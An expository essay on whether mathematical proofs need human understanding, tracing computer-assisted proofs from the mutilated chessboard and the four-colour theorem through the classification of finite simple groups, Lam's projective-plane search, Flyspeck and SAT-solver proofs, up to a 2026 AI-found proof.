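# Does mathematics require that humans understand its proofs?

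## What the dispute is about

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from accepted assumptions and shows that some statement must follow from them. For most of the history of mathematics, somebody had followed every accepted proof from beginning to end. That changed in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, a statement about colouring maps, with a computer that worked through more cases than any reader could. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Soon afterwards the mathematician Gamburd (2026) noted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly reported reading the proof in full. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since 1976 about what mathematics gains and loses from such proofs.

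### A chessboard with two corners missing

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black posed the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off. The board has 62 squares left and each domino covers two neighbouring squares, so the dominoes have exactly the right area.

One way to find out whether dominoes can cover the board is to try every arrangement. A program lays a domino on the first free square, pointing across or down, and moves on to the next free square. When it gets stuck, it takes back its last choice and tries the other one. Eventually the program runs out of choices without having covered the board, which proves that no covering exists.

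The other proof takes two lines. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

Both methods show that the dominoes cannot cover the board, but only the colouring argument explains why. Because it identifies the obstacle, it also applies to a board of ten by ten or a thousand by thousand, and to the removal of any two squares of the same colour. The program would have to search each of these cases separately.

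The work of starting again grows steeply with the size of the board. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, used larger versions of the puzzle to test programs called SAT solvers. Such a program takes a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Here each possible position of a domino gets a variable, and the conditions require that exactly one domino cover each square. If no values work, the solver writes out a proof, which is a long list of further conditions, called clauses, each added under a fixed rule and ending in a contradiction. The colouring argument is as short for a board of twenty by twenty as for a smaller one, but one solver's proof for that board had over 65 million clauses. Reading them nonstop at one second each would take more than two years.

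The same experiments suggest that a proof's quality depends on whether it contains the key idea rather than on whether a person or a machine produced it, and a machine can check a proof with or without that idea. Bryant and colleagues also built proofs that give each horizontal domino a weight of 1 or 2, depending on the colour of the square where it begins, and keep a running total from column to column, recording only the remainder on division by three. These proofs express the colour mismatch in a form that a machine can check, and they need only about a million clauses for a board of 140 by 140.

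### Formal and informal proofs

The two-line colouring argument is an informal proof, meaning that it is written in ordinary mathematical language to convince and inform a trained reader. Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. They leave out whatever the reader can supply. The colouring argument, for instance, relies on the unstated fact that neighbouring squares on a chessboard differ in colour.

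A formal proof states every step. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that the mathematician David Hilbert stated about a century ago. A proof is a finite sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in a formal language, ending with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom, from a list fixed in advance, or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if line 4 is "it is raining" and line 9 is "if it is raining, the street is wet", line 10 may be "the street is wet". A reader can check the proof by comparing the symbols in its lines, without knowing what the statements mean.

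Mathematicians adopted this as the official account of what a proof is, but they do not write that way. Nesterov knows of nobody who ever tried to submit an article written in Hilbert's system. Daily work can be far from the official account even for basic notions. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the Fields medallist Venkatesh admits to not really knowing the axioms that define a group, one of the elementary structures of algebra. When a course calls for the definition, Venkatesh imagines examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until they separate the two.

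In this dispute, to certify a theorem is to show that it is true, and to explain it is to show why. The exhaustive search certifies the chessboard theorem, while the colouring argument both certifies and explains it. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, points out that this distinction is hard to see in ordinary practice, where one text usually does both, and that the four-colour proof made it visible.

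Making a proof more explicit does not by itself explain it, and even a short proof can be hard to follow. Venkatesh gives the example of William McCune's proof that a single equation is enough to define a group, which he found with OTTER, a program from Argonne National Laboratory. The proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and invites the reader to work out how each leads to the next, which is nearly hopeless. The difficulty goes back to a decision about what should count as one step. In 1965 the logician John Robinson observed that a step of deduction had always had to be simple enough for a person to grasp in a single act of thought, and that computers made this limit unnecessary. Breaking McCune's lines into steps that a person can follow makes the proof unmanageably long.

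### Three questions

People who disagree about computer proofs are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether anyone knows that the theorem is true, whether anyone has proved it, or whether the proof achieves the aims of mathematics.

Somebody who has run the exhaustive search several times, with a carefully written program and on different machines, has very good grounds for believing that the dominoes cannot cover the board. Few people on any side would deny that this is knowledge, but they disagree about what kind it is. Philosophers call knowledge a priori when a person can have it by reasoning alone, and a posteriori when it rests partly on experience or experiment. The colouring argument gives a priori knowledge to anyone who thinks it through. Somebody who ran the search also relies on the program having done what its author meant and on the chip having worked,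 which are facts about a physical object on a particular day. Philosophers have disagreed since the four-colour proof about whether this reliance makes a theorem a partly empirical claim.

A person can know a theorem without having a proof of it, and a proof can exist without anyone knowing the theorem. A schoolchild who hears from a reliable teacher that the puzzle has no solution knows it by testimony, meaning by trusting what someone reports, but has no proof. A correct formal proof that sits on a disk before anyone has checked it is a proof by Hilbert's definition, but nobody yet knows anything because of it. So whether the 65 million clauses prove the theorem depends on what "proof" means. Such a list is a proof by Hilbert's standard. Gamburd quotes an older-sounding standard from Venkatesh, that a proof is "an argument compelling consensus", and by that standard the question is who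 was compelled and how.

Even if both of these points are settled in the machine's favour, someone may still find the search a disappointing way to learn about chessboards. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, says on its page about the problem that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Gamburd cites this sentence against the proof of September 2026. If understanding is the aim of mathematics, a theorem can be known and proved while the work that mattered remains undone. This is a claim about aims, so better software for checking proofs cannot refute it. It also doesn't count against the correctness of any machine proof, though critics sometimes write as if it did.

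### The old demand for insight and the old dream of a machine

Both sides of the argument predate computers. In the third rule of the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of about 1628, René Descartes wrote that one should study what one can clearly see for oneself or deduce with certainty, and leave aside what other people have thought. He held that someone who had memorised every proof by others but could not solve problems would not be a mathematician. Nobody can hold a hundred steps in mind at once, so his seventh rule was to go through a long deduction repeatedly, until the mind passes from the first step to the last so quickly that it hardly relies on memory.

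John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published at the end of 1689, made the same distinction. For Locke, a demonstration connects two ideas through intermediate ones, and the person must see the connection at every step. Someone who works through the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles knows the fact, but someone who accepts it because a trustworthy mathematician says so has, on Locke's account, only a well-founded probability. Applied strictly, this standard would leave a working mathematician with little knowledge beyond the theorems he or she had personally checked, and most people today would accept that testimony can give knowledge. Gamburd nevertheless holds that the Enlightenment's trust in mathematics rested on the premise of Descartes and Locke that seeing why is the only way to come to know, and argues that the events of 2026 have dissolved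 that premise.

The mechanical ideal grew out of a fear of error. By the late nineteenth century mathematicians had met curves that defied intuition and paradoxes in the theory of infinite sets. Gottlob Frege published a formal language for logic in 1879, and Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell rebuilt large parts of mathematics in such a language between 1910 and 1913. Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* of 1899 made proofs in geometry independent of pictures. According to a remark that a colleague attributed to Hilbert, one should be able to replace "point, line, plane" by "table, chair, beer glass" without affecting the proofs. Hilbert still expected mathematicians to think about points and lines. Enayat explains that Hilbert's later programme aimed to turn formal proofs into objects of mathematical study, in the hope of showing that the axioms would never lead to a contradiction.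 In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of any reasonable strength cannot prove its own consistency and can neither prove nor disprove some statements of arithmetic.

Henri Poincaré reviewed Hilbert's book in 1902. He observed that one could give the axioms to a reasoning machine, such as the "logical piano" of the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, and it would produce all of geometry. Jevons's own description, reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *Logical Piano Lessons*, compares the instrument to a large accordion or a very small piano, with 21 keys. The user pressed keys to enter premises, and the mechanism hid the combinations that the premises ruled out. Poincaré later compared the method to the legendary Chicago machine that takes in live pigs and turns out hams and sausages. The geometer would have no more need than a machine to know what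 the theorems meant.

Gamburd is right that Poincaré thought the machine valuable, though readers sometimes take these images for mockery. Poincaré valued it because it understands nothing, so if it can derive the theorems, no unstated assumption has slipped in from intuition. He objected to treating this as the whole of mathematics, which would be like identifying the art of chess with the rules for moving the pieces. In *Science and Method* (1908) he asked what it is to understand a demonstration, and answered that a few people are content once they have checked each inference, but most want to know why the inferences "link together in this order rather than another".

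Heinrich Behmann, a student of Hilbert's, lectured in 1921 on the search for a fixed procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement. The text appears in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem* (2015). Behmann called such a procedure "mechanical or machine-like thinking", suggested that a machine might one day carry it out, and remarked that success would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure can exist. Their result leaves open how many theorems a machine can find, and it does not apply to the much easier task of checking a written proof.

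### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in its formal language. Two widely used examples are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). The user, who may be a person or an AI system, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof. Writing every elementary inference would be too tedious, so the user gives larger steps and the program fills in the small ones. Rewriting an informal proof into a form that such a program accepts is called formalization. A small component, the kernel, checks the completed proof against the rules and accepts or rejects it. A fault elsewhere in the program may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it, so trust in the result depends on the kernel. SAT solvers also came to rely on separate checking. Bryant and colleagues recount that early developers found errors in their solvers long after release, and that since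 2016 the main annual competition has required each solver to supply a proof that can be checked separately. The kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended by the theorem, so a person has to read the definitions and decide.

A proof assistant in this sense only checks proofs. In *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, Buzzard (2024) still asked whether computers would one day start to reason themselves. AI produced both the argument of the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof and the 616,000 lines of Lean code that came with it.

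### Four positions

Some philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, hold that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a human must be able to go through all of it, check it and recognise it as the same proof again. Their most direct opponents hold that a correctly checked formal proof is a proof whether or not any human can read it. Others hold that an argument becomes a proof when the mathematical community has tested it and come to accept it. A fourth group can accept that a machine has proved a theorem and still object, because they hold that the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand why its theorems are true.

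## The four-colour theorem and its computer proof

The argument between these positions began with a problem about colouring maps. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner do not count as neighbours. Three colours are not always enough, because a country can have three neighbours that all border one another.

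Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. His brother Frederick asked his teacher, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, about it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Colorful Problem That Has Long Frustrated Mathematicians*, De Morgan wrote to a colleague that a student had asked him to give a reason for a fact "which I did not know was a fact". Few people took an interest until Arthur Cayley raised the problem again in 1878.

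In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under Cayley, published a proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error in 1890. Every correct proof since then has used Kempe's method of recolouring.

### Kempe's argument and its error

The colouring depends only on which countries border each other, so mathematicians replace the map with a network. Each country becomes a dot, called a vertex, and a line, called an edge, joins the vertices of neighbouring countries. The number of edges that meet at a vertex is its degree. They can add edges until every region of the drawing, including the outer one, is a triangle. Extra edges only add restrictions, so a colouring of the triangulated network also works for the original map.

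Suppose the theorem is false. Then some networks need a fifth colour, and one of these has the fewest vertices. Every network with fewer vertices than this one has a four-colouring. Kempe tried to reach a contradiction by showing that this smallest counterexample must have one too.

He first showed that the network must contain a vertex with at most five neighbours. This follows from Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and regions. Every region is a triangle with three edges, and every edge borders two regions, so 3F = 2E. Putting F = 2E/3 into Euler's formula and multiplying by six gives 6V − 2E = 12. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees of the vertices (the number of edges meeting at each) add up to 2E. Subtracting each vertex's degree from 6 and adding the results therefore gives 6V − 2E, which is 12. Since this total is positive, some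 vertex has a degree below six.

Kempe then removed such a vertex and four-coloured the rest, which is possible because the rest is smaller than the smallest counterexample. If the vertex has at most three neighbours, a colour is free for it. If it has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour and all the vertices connected to it by paths of red and blue vertices form a Kempe chain. If this chain does not include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it turns the red neighbour blue without creating a conflict, so red is free for the missing vertex. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, then the chain and the missing vertex together contain a closed loop that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The green–yellow chain from the green neighbour cannot cross this loop to reach the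 yellow neighbour, so swapping green and yellow along it frees green.

The case of five neighbours is harder. Suppose their colours are red, green, red, blue and yellow, in order around the missing vertex. If the green–blue chain from the green neighbour doesn't reach the blue neighbour, or the green–yellow chain doesn't reach the yellow one, a swap along that chain frees green as before. If both chains do reach them, the green–blue chain separates the red neighbour beside blue from the yellow neighbour, so Kempe swapped red and yellow starting from that red neighbour. The green–yellow chain separates the other red neighbour from the blue neighbour, so he swapped red and blue starting there. Neither neighbour is red any more, so red seems to be free.

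Each swap is valid by itself, but the two barriers can cross because both contain green vertices. The red–yellow swap can then turn part of the green–yellow barrier red, which leaves a gap, and the second swap may no longer work. Heawood noticed this and adapted the argument to prove a weaker theorem, that five colours are enough for every map. With five colours available, five neighbours are a problem only if they all have different colours, and then a single swap of the kind that works for four neighbours frees a colour.

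### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's plan remained usable despite his mistake. A configuration is a small patch of the network, specified by how its vertices connect and by their degrees. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulated network contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if every four-colouring of the rest of the network extends to the patch, either directly or after some Kempe swaps. A smallest counterexample cannot contain a reducible configuration, so finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem.

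Kempe's set consisted of single vertices with two, three, four or five neighbours. It is unavoidable, but the vertex with five neighbours is not reducible, so later mathematicians looked for larger patches to replace it. To prove that their sets were unavoidable, they used a technique called discharging, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented and Wolfgang Haken named. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, illustrates discharging with Paul Wernicke's 1904 result that if no vertex has fewer than five neighbours, then some vertex with five neighbours is next to another with five or six.

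To prove this, suppose that a network contains neither pair. Give each vertex a charge of 6 minus its degree, so that a vertex of degree five gets 1, a vertex of degree six gets 0, a vertex of degree seven gets −1, and so on. The total is 12. Then move one fifth of a unit from every vertex of degree five to each of its neighbours, all of which have degree seven or more. Vertices of degree five end with nothing. A vertex of degree seven could become positive only if it had at least six neighbours of degree five, but two of those would have to be next to each other, which the assumption rules out. Vertices of higher degree start with less charge and also stay negative. So no vertex has a positive charge, which is a contradiction because moving charge around cannot change the total of 12. Wernicke's set is therefore unavoidable.

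Wernicke's patches were too small to be reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a larger patch, a diamond of four vertices of degree five, is reducible. Six vertices surround the diamond, and this ring can be coloured in essentially 31 ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond. For each of the other 15, Birkhoff had to show that suitable Kempe swaps turn it into a colouring that extends, however the chains run through the rest of the network.

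The number of colourings grows quickly with the size of the ring, and a ring of fourteen vertices has 199,291. Edward Moore of the University of Wisconsin constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of eleven or fewer vertices, so any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at least twelve. A ring of that size has at least 22,144 colourings. Wilson concludes that a proof of this kind without a computer is almost certainly out of reach. That limit applies only to this approach, and somebody may still find a different method.

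### What people did and what the computer did

Heesch had been working on the problem since about 1935. In 1948 he lectured on it at the University of Kiel, where Haken was a student in the audience. Heesch estimated that a proof might involve ten thousand cases, and he had checked five hundred of them, at about one a day. By 1965 Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher working with Heesch, had a computer program that could test configurations for reducibility.

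Heesch and others collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken instead looked first for an unavoidable set of configurations that seemed likely to be reducible, and left the testing until later. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls that when Haken visited Yale soon after the proof, he could almost always tell at a glance whether a small network was reducible, although the computer took a long time to determine this. Haken seemed to Lipton to treat the proof as an engineering project, with spare strength built in, as in a bridge.

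Kenneth Appel, an experienced programmer at the University of Illinois, joined Haken in 1972. For about three years they used a computer both to look for unavoidable sets and to test configurations. About every two weeks they read the output and changed the discharging rules or the program. They later wrote that the program's strategies were often cleverer than anything they would have tried themselves. Late in 1975 they found a better way to move the charges, but using it would have meant rewriting the program from the beginning, so they decided to carry out the final version by hand.

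Appel and Haken did the complicated part of the proof themselves and left the repetitive part to a computer. They devised 487 discharging rules and worked by hand through about 10,000 neighbourhoods in which positive charge remained. With help from the graduate student John Koch, they used about 1,200 hours of computer time to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. When a test took longer than ninety minutes on one machine, or thirty on a faster one, they dropped the configuration and found a substitute. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person about five years of forty-hour weeks.

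Appel and Haken finished in late June 1976. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month reading 700 pages of the handwork and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the other fifty took five days. Haken was impressed by how little damage the mistakes had done, since a configuration that failed could nearly always be swapped for another. Appel and Haken announced the result on 22 July 1976 and published it in December 1977. They cut the set from 1,936 configurations in the first version to 1,482 in the published one by removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones. In the University of Illinois' *color controversy* (2009), Haken says that he and Appel "did the last 20 percent" and that four earlier generations had done the rest.

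### Polite applause

Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who was there, expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Mathematicians told him they were uneasy about the computer, and several suggested that the printouts might contain an error. Some hoped for a much shorter proof. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, the *New York Times* at first declined to report the result because earlier proofs of the theorem had all been false. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist who had doubted two years earlier that the method could work, responded more warmly, with a verse comparing Haken to the slayer of a sea monster.

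*The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) collects several objections about reliability. Paul Halmos compared the computer to an oracle and trusted it no more than a fortune teller. Pierre Deligne, a Fields medallist, said that computers also make mistakes and that theirs are harder to find. He added, "I believe in a proof if I understand it, if it's clear." Ted Swart, who had been working on a rival proof, answered that computers, unlike people, do not get tired. Kempe's proof supports Swart's point, since it was short enough for anyone to read and its error still went unnoticed for eleven years. But that does not show that a particular program is free of errors. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that reliance on a machine had made the theorem partly an empirical claim.

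Other mathematicians, including Halmos, complained that the proof taught them nothing, and even a perfectly reliable computer would not have satisfied them. Ian Stewart accepted that each configuration was reducible but found no reason why a complete set of them should exist. He called the answer "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The geometer William Thurston later took the controversy as a sign that mathematicians wanted understanding and had little doubt about the theorem. At a Royal Society meeting in 2004, Lipton heard Paul Cohen argue strongly that the role of a proof is to give insight, not to check that something is true. A reader of Lipton's essay replied that the insight lies in the structure of the argument, and that nobody would learn much from the details of individual configurations anyway.

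That reply is partly right. The structure explains how a fact about the whole network, the total of 12, forces certain small patches to appear, and how recolouring then rules each of them out. But Stewart asks why the patches that must appear can also be ruled out by recolouring. Appel and Haken could answer that large enough patches are usually reducible, which was the hunch behind their search, but they did not prove this in general.

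The harshest reaction came from the head of a mathematics department, who would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He reasoned that since no one could now be the first to solve the problem, no first-rate mathematician would work on it, and a decent proof might never be found. Appel agreed that a clean, elegant proof would have been nicer. Haken said in 1978 that the full proof could be printed, "but who wanted to see it?"

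In 1986 Appel and Haken admitted that few mathematicians had read their papers in any detail. The proof took up 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche with thousands of individual checks. The journal had chosen two experts as referees, and Appel had gone through the discharging argument step by step with one of them, Jean Mayer, in France. The most thorough outside check came from Ulrich Schmidt, a German student who worked through about 40 percent of the discharging part for a master's thesis. He found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to repair, and rumours that the proof had collapsed spread in the early 1980s. Appel and Haken answered the rumours in a 1986 article and published a corrected version of the proof as a book in 1989. According to Wilson, nobody has found a significant error since. The mistake Schmidt found and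 the 800 that Laurel Appel found were all in the part that people had written by hand, although most of the worry had been about the computer.

### Two ways of rebuilding the proof

In 1993 the graph theorists Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas wanted to use the theorem in other work and decided to make sure it was true. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) explain that they tried to read the existing proof and very soon gave up. They thought using a computer might be a necessary evil, but they were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the work done by hand. After a year they had their own proof, which used the same general approach.

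Robertson and colleagues used an unavoidable set of 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. They also proved Heesch's conjecture that one need only look at vertices within two steps of a vertex with positive charge. This removed the awkward cases in which a large patch wraps around and meets itself. People can check the argument by hand when the central vertex has degree five or six, or twelve and above. For degrees seven to eleven, the argument is about 13,000 lines long, and they wrote it in a formal language so that a program could check it in about twenty minutes. Testing the 633 configurations took about three hours.

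The new proof was much easier to check, even though it left more of the checking to machines. Two students wrote their own programs for the unavoidability part, in a different programming language, and found no discrepancies. Others confirmed the reducibility part. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas notes that readers still have to trust the hardware and the compiler, which translates the programs into machine instructions, because nobody had proved that either was free of faults. He thought the same computer error was far less likely to appear on every machine than a person was to make a mistake checking so many cases.

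The simpler proof did not meet Stewart's objection. Seven of the 32 rules follow a system that Robertson and colleagues derived from a method of Mayer's. They found the other 25 by trial and error and say that these have no particular plan. The number 633 has no special meaning either. They had found an unavoidable set of 591 configurations by allowing a further method of proving configurations reducible, but gave it up to keep the argument simpler. They could also have replaced three rules with a single one, which would have added about twenty configurations. Thomas wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

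In 2004 the French computer scientist Georges Gonthier dealt with the remaining doubts about correctness by formalizing the proof of Robertson and colleagues in the proof assistant Coq. He stated in axioms what "map" and "four-colourable" mean, then wrote some sixty thousand lines of formal proof, which Coq accepted. Readers now have to trust Coq's kernel and Gonthier's definitions, but not a program written for this one theorem or the agreement between such a program and its description in a journal. The theorem became one of the most thoroughly certified in mathematics. However, because Gonthier formalized the existing argument, his version does not add to the explanation of why four colours suffice.

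### The proof of 2026

Contrary to the department head's prediction, mathematicians returned to the problem. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes it as one of the problems that continue to haunt researchers after they are solved. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result. The earlier proofs show that a triangulated network contains at least one reducible configuration or one short cycle that also allows a reduction. The new proof shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the network, and that they do not touch one another. They occur even in large "flat" areas, where all the charge has evened out to zero.

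This also makes colouring faster. For a network with n vertices, the method of Robertson and colleagues takes a number of steps that grows like n². It repeatedly removes a small piece, colours what is left and puts the piece back. Inoue and colleagues can remove many pieces at once, and their number of steps grows only like n log n.

The new proof uses far more computation than its predecessors. It has over 8,200 configurations, and the analysis covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods, so the program sorts the neighbourhoods into groups and deals with each group as a whole. The checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Nobody needs to look at the configurations, which are in a file that only the programs read. Inoue and colleagues did not produce a formal proof. That would require a proof system with a formal account of the programming language C++, and the computation is much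 larger than Gonthier's. They intend people to read and verify everything, including the code, but not the running of the programs.

The result partly answers Stewart. If reducible configurations turn up almost everywhere in a network, it is less of a coincidence that every network contains one. The discharging argument now also covers the areas where the charge is zero, which earlier proofs could ignore. But it still takes computation to show that each of the 8,200 configurations is reducible, and every known correct proof of the theorem depends on a computer.

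## Later proofs that no one has read in full, from 1989 to 2026

Critics often blamed the computer for the fact that nobody could read through the four-colour proof. At about the same time, group theorists were finishing a proof that nobody has read through either, although people wrote nearly all of it.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Mathematicians can break most finite groups down into smaller ones. The rest are called simple groups, and they make up all the others much as prime numbers make up the whole numbers. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group, which together consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

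The proof fills between 10,000 and 20,000 journal pages, in some 500 articles by about a hundred people. Its plan resembles Kempe's. If the list is incomplete, there is a smallest simple group missing from it. All the simple groups inside this one are on the list, which restricts its structure so much that one can eventually show it is on the list too. This requires treating many kinds of group separately. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson needed 255 pages for one early step, which shows that a simple group with an odd number of elements must have a prime number of them. Computers helped to construct several of the sporadic groups, but in most cases shorter arguments later replaced the calculations.

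In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced that the proof was complete. He was relying on a long manuscript by Geoffrey Mason about one class of cases, the quasithin groups, but Mason had neither finished nor published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years closing the gap, and their 2004 proof is 1,221 pages long. Aschbacher admitted at the time that ten years earlier he had often called the classification a theorem although he knew that, formally, it wasn't one. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with a smaller case that everyone had overlooked because of a miscalculation.

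Mathematicians in other fields cited the theorem throughout those years. They relied on the testimony of a few dozen specialists, each of whom had read some of the articles and could explain how they fitted together. That testimony turned out to be reliable about the theorem but not about the state of the proof. Since 1994 a small group has been publishing a revised proof, planned at about 5,000 pages, partly so that the argument is not lost when the people who know it die.

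### Lam's search for a plane of order 10

A finite projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one common line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points, with n + 1 on each line. Mathematicians can construct a plane whenever n is a power of a prime, and a theorem of 1949 rules out some other orders, including 6. The smallest order these results leave undecided is 10. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with eleven points on each line.

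Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz of Concordia University in Montreal showed by computer that no such plane exists. They could not try every way of drawing 111 lines, so they used an idea from the theory of error-correcting codes. A plane can be written as a table that has a row for each line and a column for each point, with a 1 where the point lies on the line and a 0 elsewhere. Adding rows together, with 1 + 1 = 0, produces rows called codewords. The numbers of codewords with 12, 15 and 16 ones determine how many codewords have any other number of ones. By 1986, theory and earlier computer searches had shown that all three numbers would be zero, so a plane of order 10 would have exactly 24,675 codewords with nineteen ones. The program therefore took every possible arrangement of the nineteen points marked by such a codeword and tried to extend it to a complete plane.

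The search for a projective plane of order 10 used about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer in Princeton, mostly when the machine was otherwise idle. It ended in November 1988 without finding one, and Lam, Thiel and Swiercz published the result in 1989. Malcolm Browne's report in the *New York Times* had the headline "Is a Math Proof a Proof if No One Can Check It?"

Appel and Haken's computer had produced a positive result for each configuration, which a determined reader could at least spot-check, but a search that finds nothing gives the same output as one that mistakenly skipped the case that mattered. Lam reported that a Cray of this type made about one undetected error per thousand hours, so he expected two or three. He argued that they were very unlikely to matter, because a plane of order 10 would have contained 24,675 of the patterns and the errors would have had to make the search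 miss all of them. He still called the result experimental and hoped for an independent check or, better, a theoretical explanation.

A second search agreed with the first in 2011. In 2021 Curtis Bright and four colleagues repeated the work with SAT solvers, which produced a checkable proof. They also found no plane, but they discovered inconsistencies in both earlier searches. People understand why a complete search would settle the question, but nobody has yet supplied the explanation Lam wanted of why order 10 is impossible.

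### Hales, the referees and Flyspeck

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74 percent. This is hard to prove because a packing goes on forever and need not have any pattern. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth showed how one might reduce the problem to a finite calculation and suggested that a computer could do it.

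In August 1998, Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, announced a proof that he had finished with his graduate student Samuel Ferguson after years of work. Hales defined a score that depends only on the balls near a given ball, and showed that if no neighbourhood scores higher than those in the pyramid, no packing can be denser. He then had to bound the score of every possible neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood gives a network on a sphere, with a vertex for each nearby ball. A program listed about 5,000 networks that could belong to a counterexample, and other programs eliminated them by solving about 100,000 linear optimisation problems. The proof also needed many inequalities between geometrical quantities. Because computers round numbers, Hales checked these inequalities with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits that are certain to enclose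 it.

The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed a panel of twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. After four years the panel reported in 2003 that it was 99 percent certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem" and would not be able to certify it in future. Most of the difficulty lay in the computer work, but the panel never reported a serious error. The *Annals* published the theoretical part in 2005, and another journal published the full version the following year.

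Hales responded in 2003 by starting Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, which he expected to take about twenty years of work. His team used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. Hales had to reorganize the argument before they could formalize it, and in 2010 he and several colleagues published a revision that listed errors in the original, none of them fatal. The team finished on 10 August 2014. Checking the geometrical inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor hours.

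Flyspeck replaced the referees' 99 percent certainty with a formal proof, which readers can trust on the same terms as Gonthier's. Gamburd counts Flyspeck among the proofs that people still understood, because a person had conceived the strategy and could explain it to another. Gamburd's claim holds for the strategy but less well for the elimination of the 5,000 networks. Stewart's complaint about the four-colour proof applies there too, because no general reason explains why every network fails.

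### Two hundred terabytes about right-angled triangles

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the positive whole numbers cannot all be coloured red or blue without some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, being all one colour. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 have a suitable colouring, which anyone can check in moments with a small program, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 do not. They proved the impossibility with a SAT solver. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red, and each triple gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. They first split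 the problem into about a million parts, chosen so that the solver could solve each part quickly. The solver then ran for about two days on 800 processor cores of a supercomputer in Texas.

The solver produced a 200-terabyte proof, and a separate program checked it. Heule and his colleagues compressed the essential information into 68 gigabytes, from which anyone with about 30,000 hours of processor time can rebuild and check the whole proof. Graham paid the prize. Another group later confirmed the result with a checking program they had proved correct in Coq. In 2017 Heule announced a two-petabyte proof, ten times as large, for a related colouring problem.

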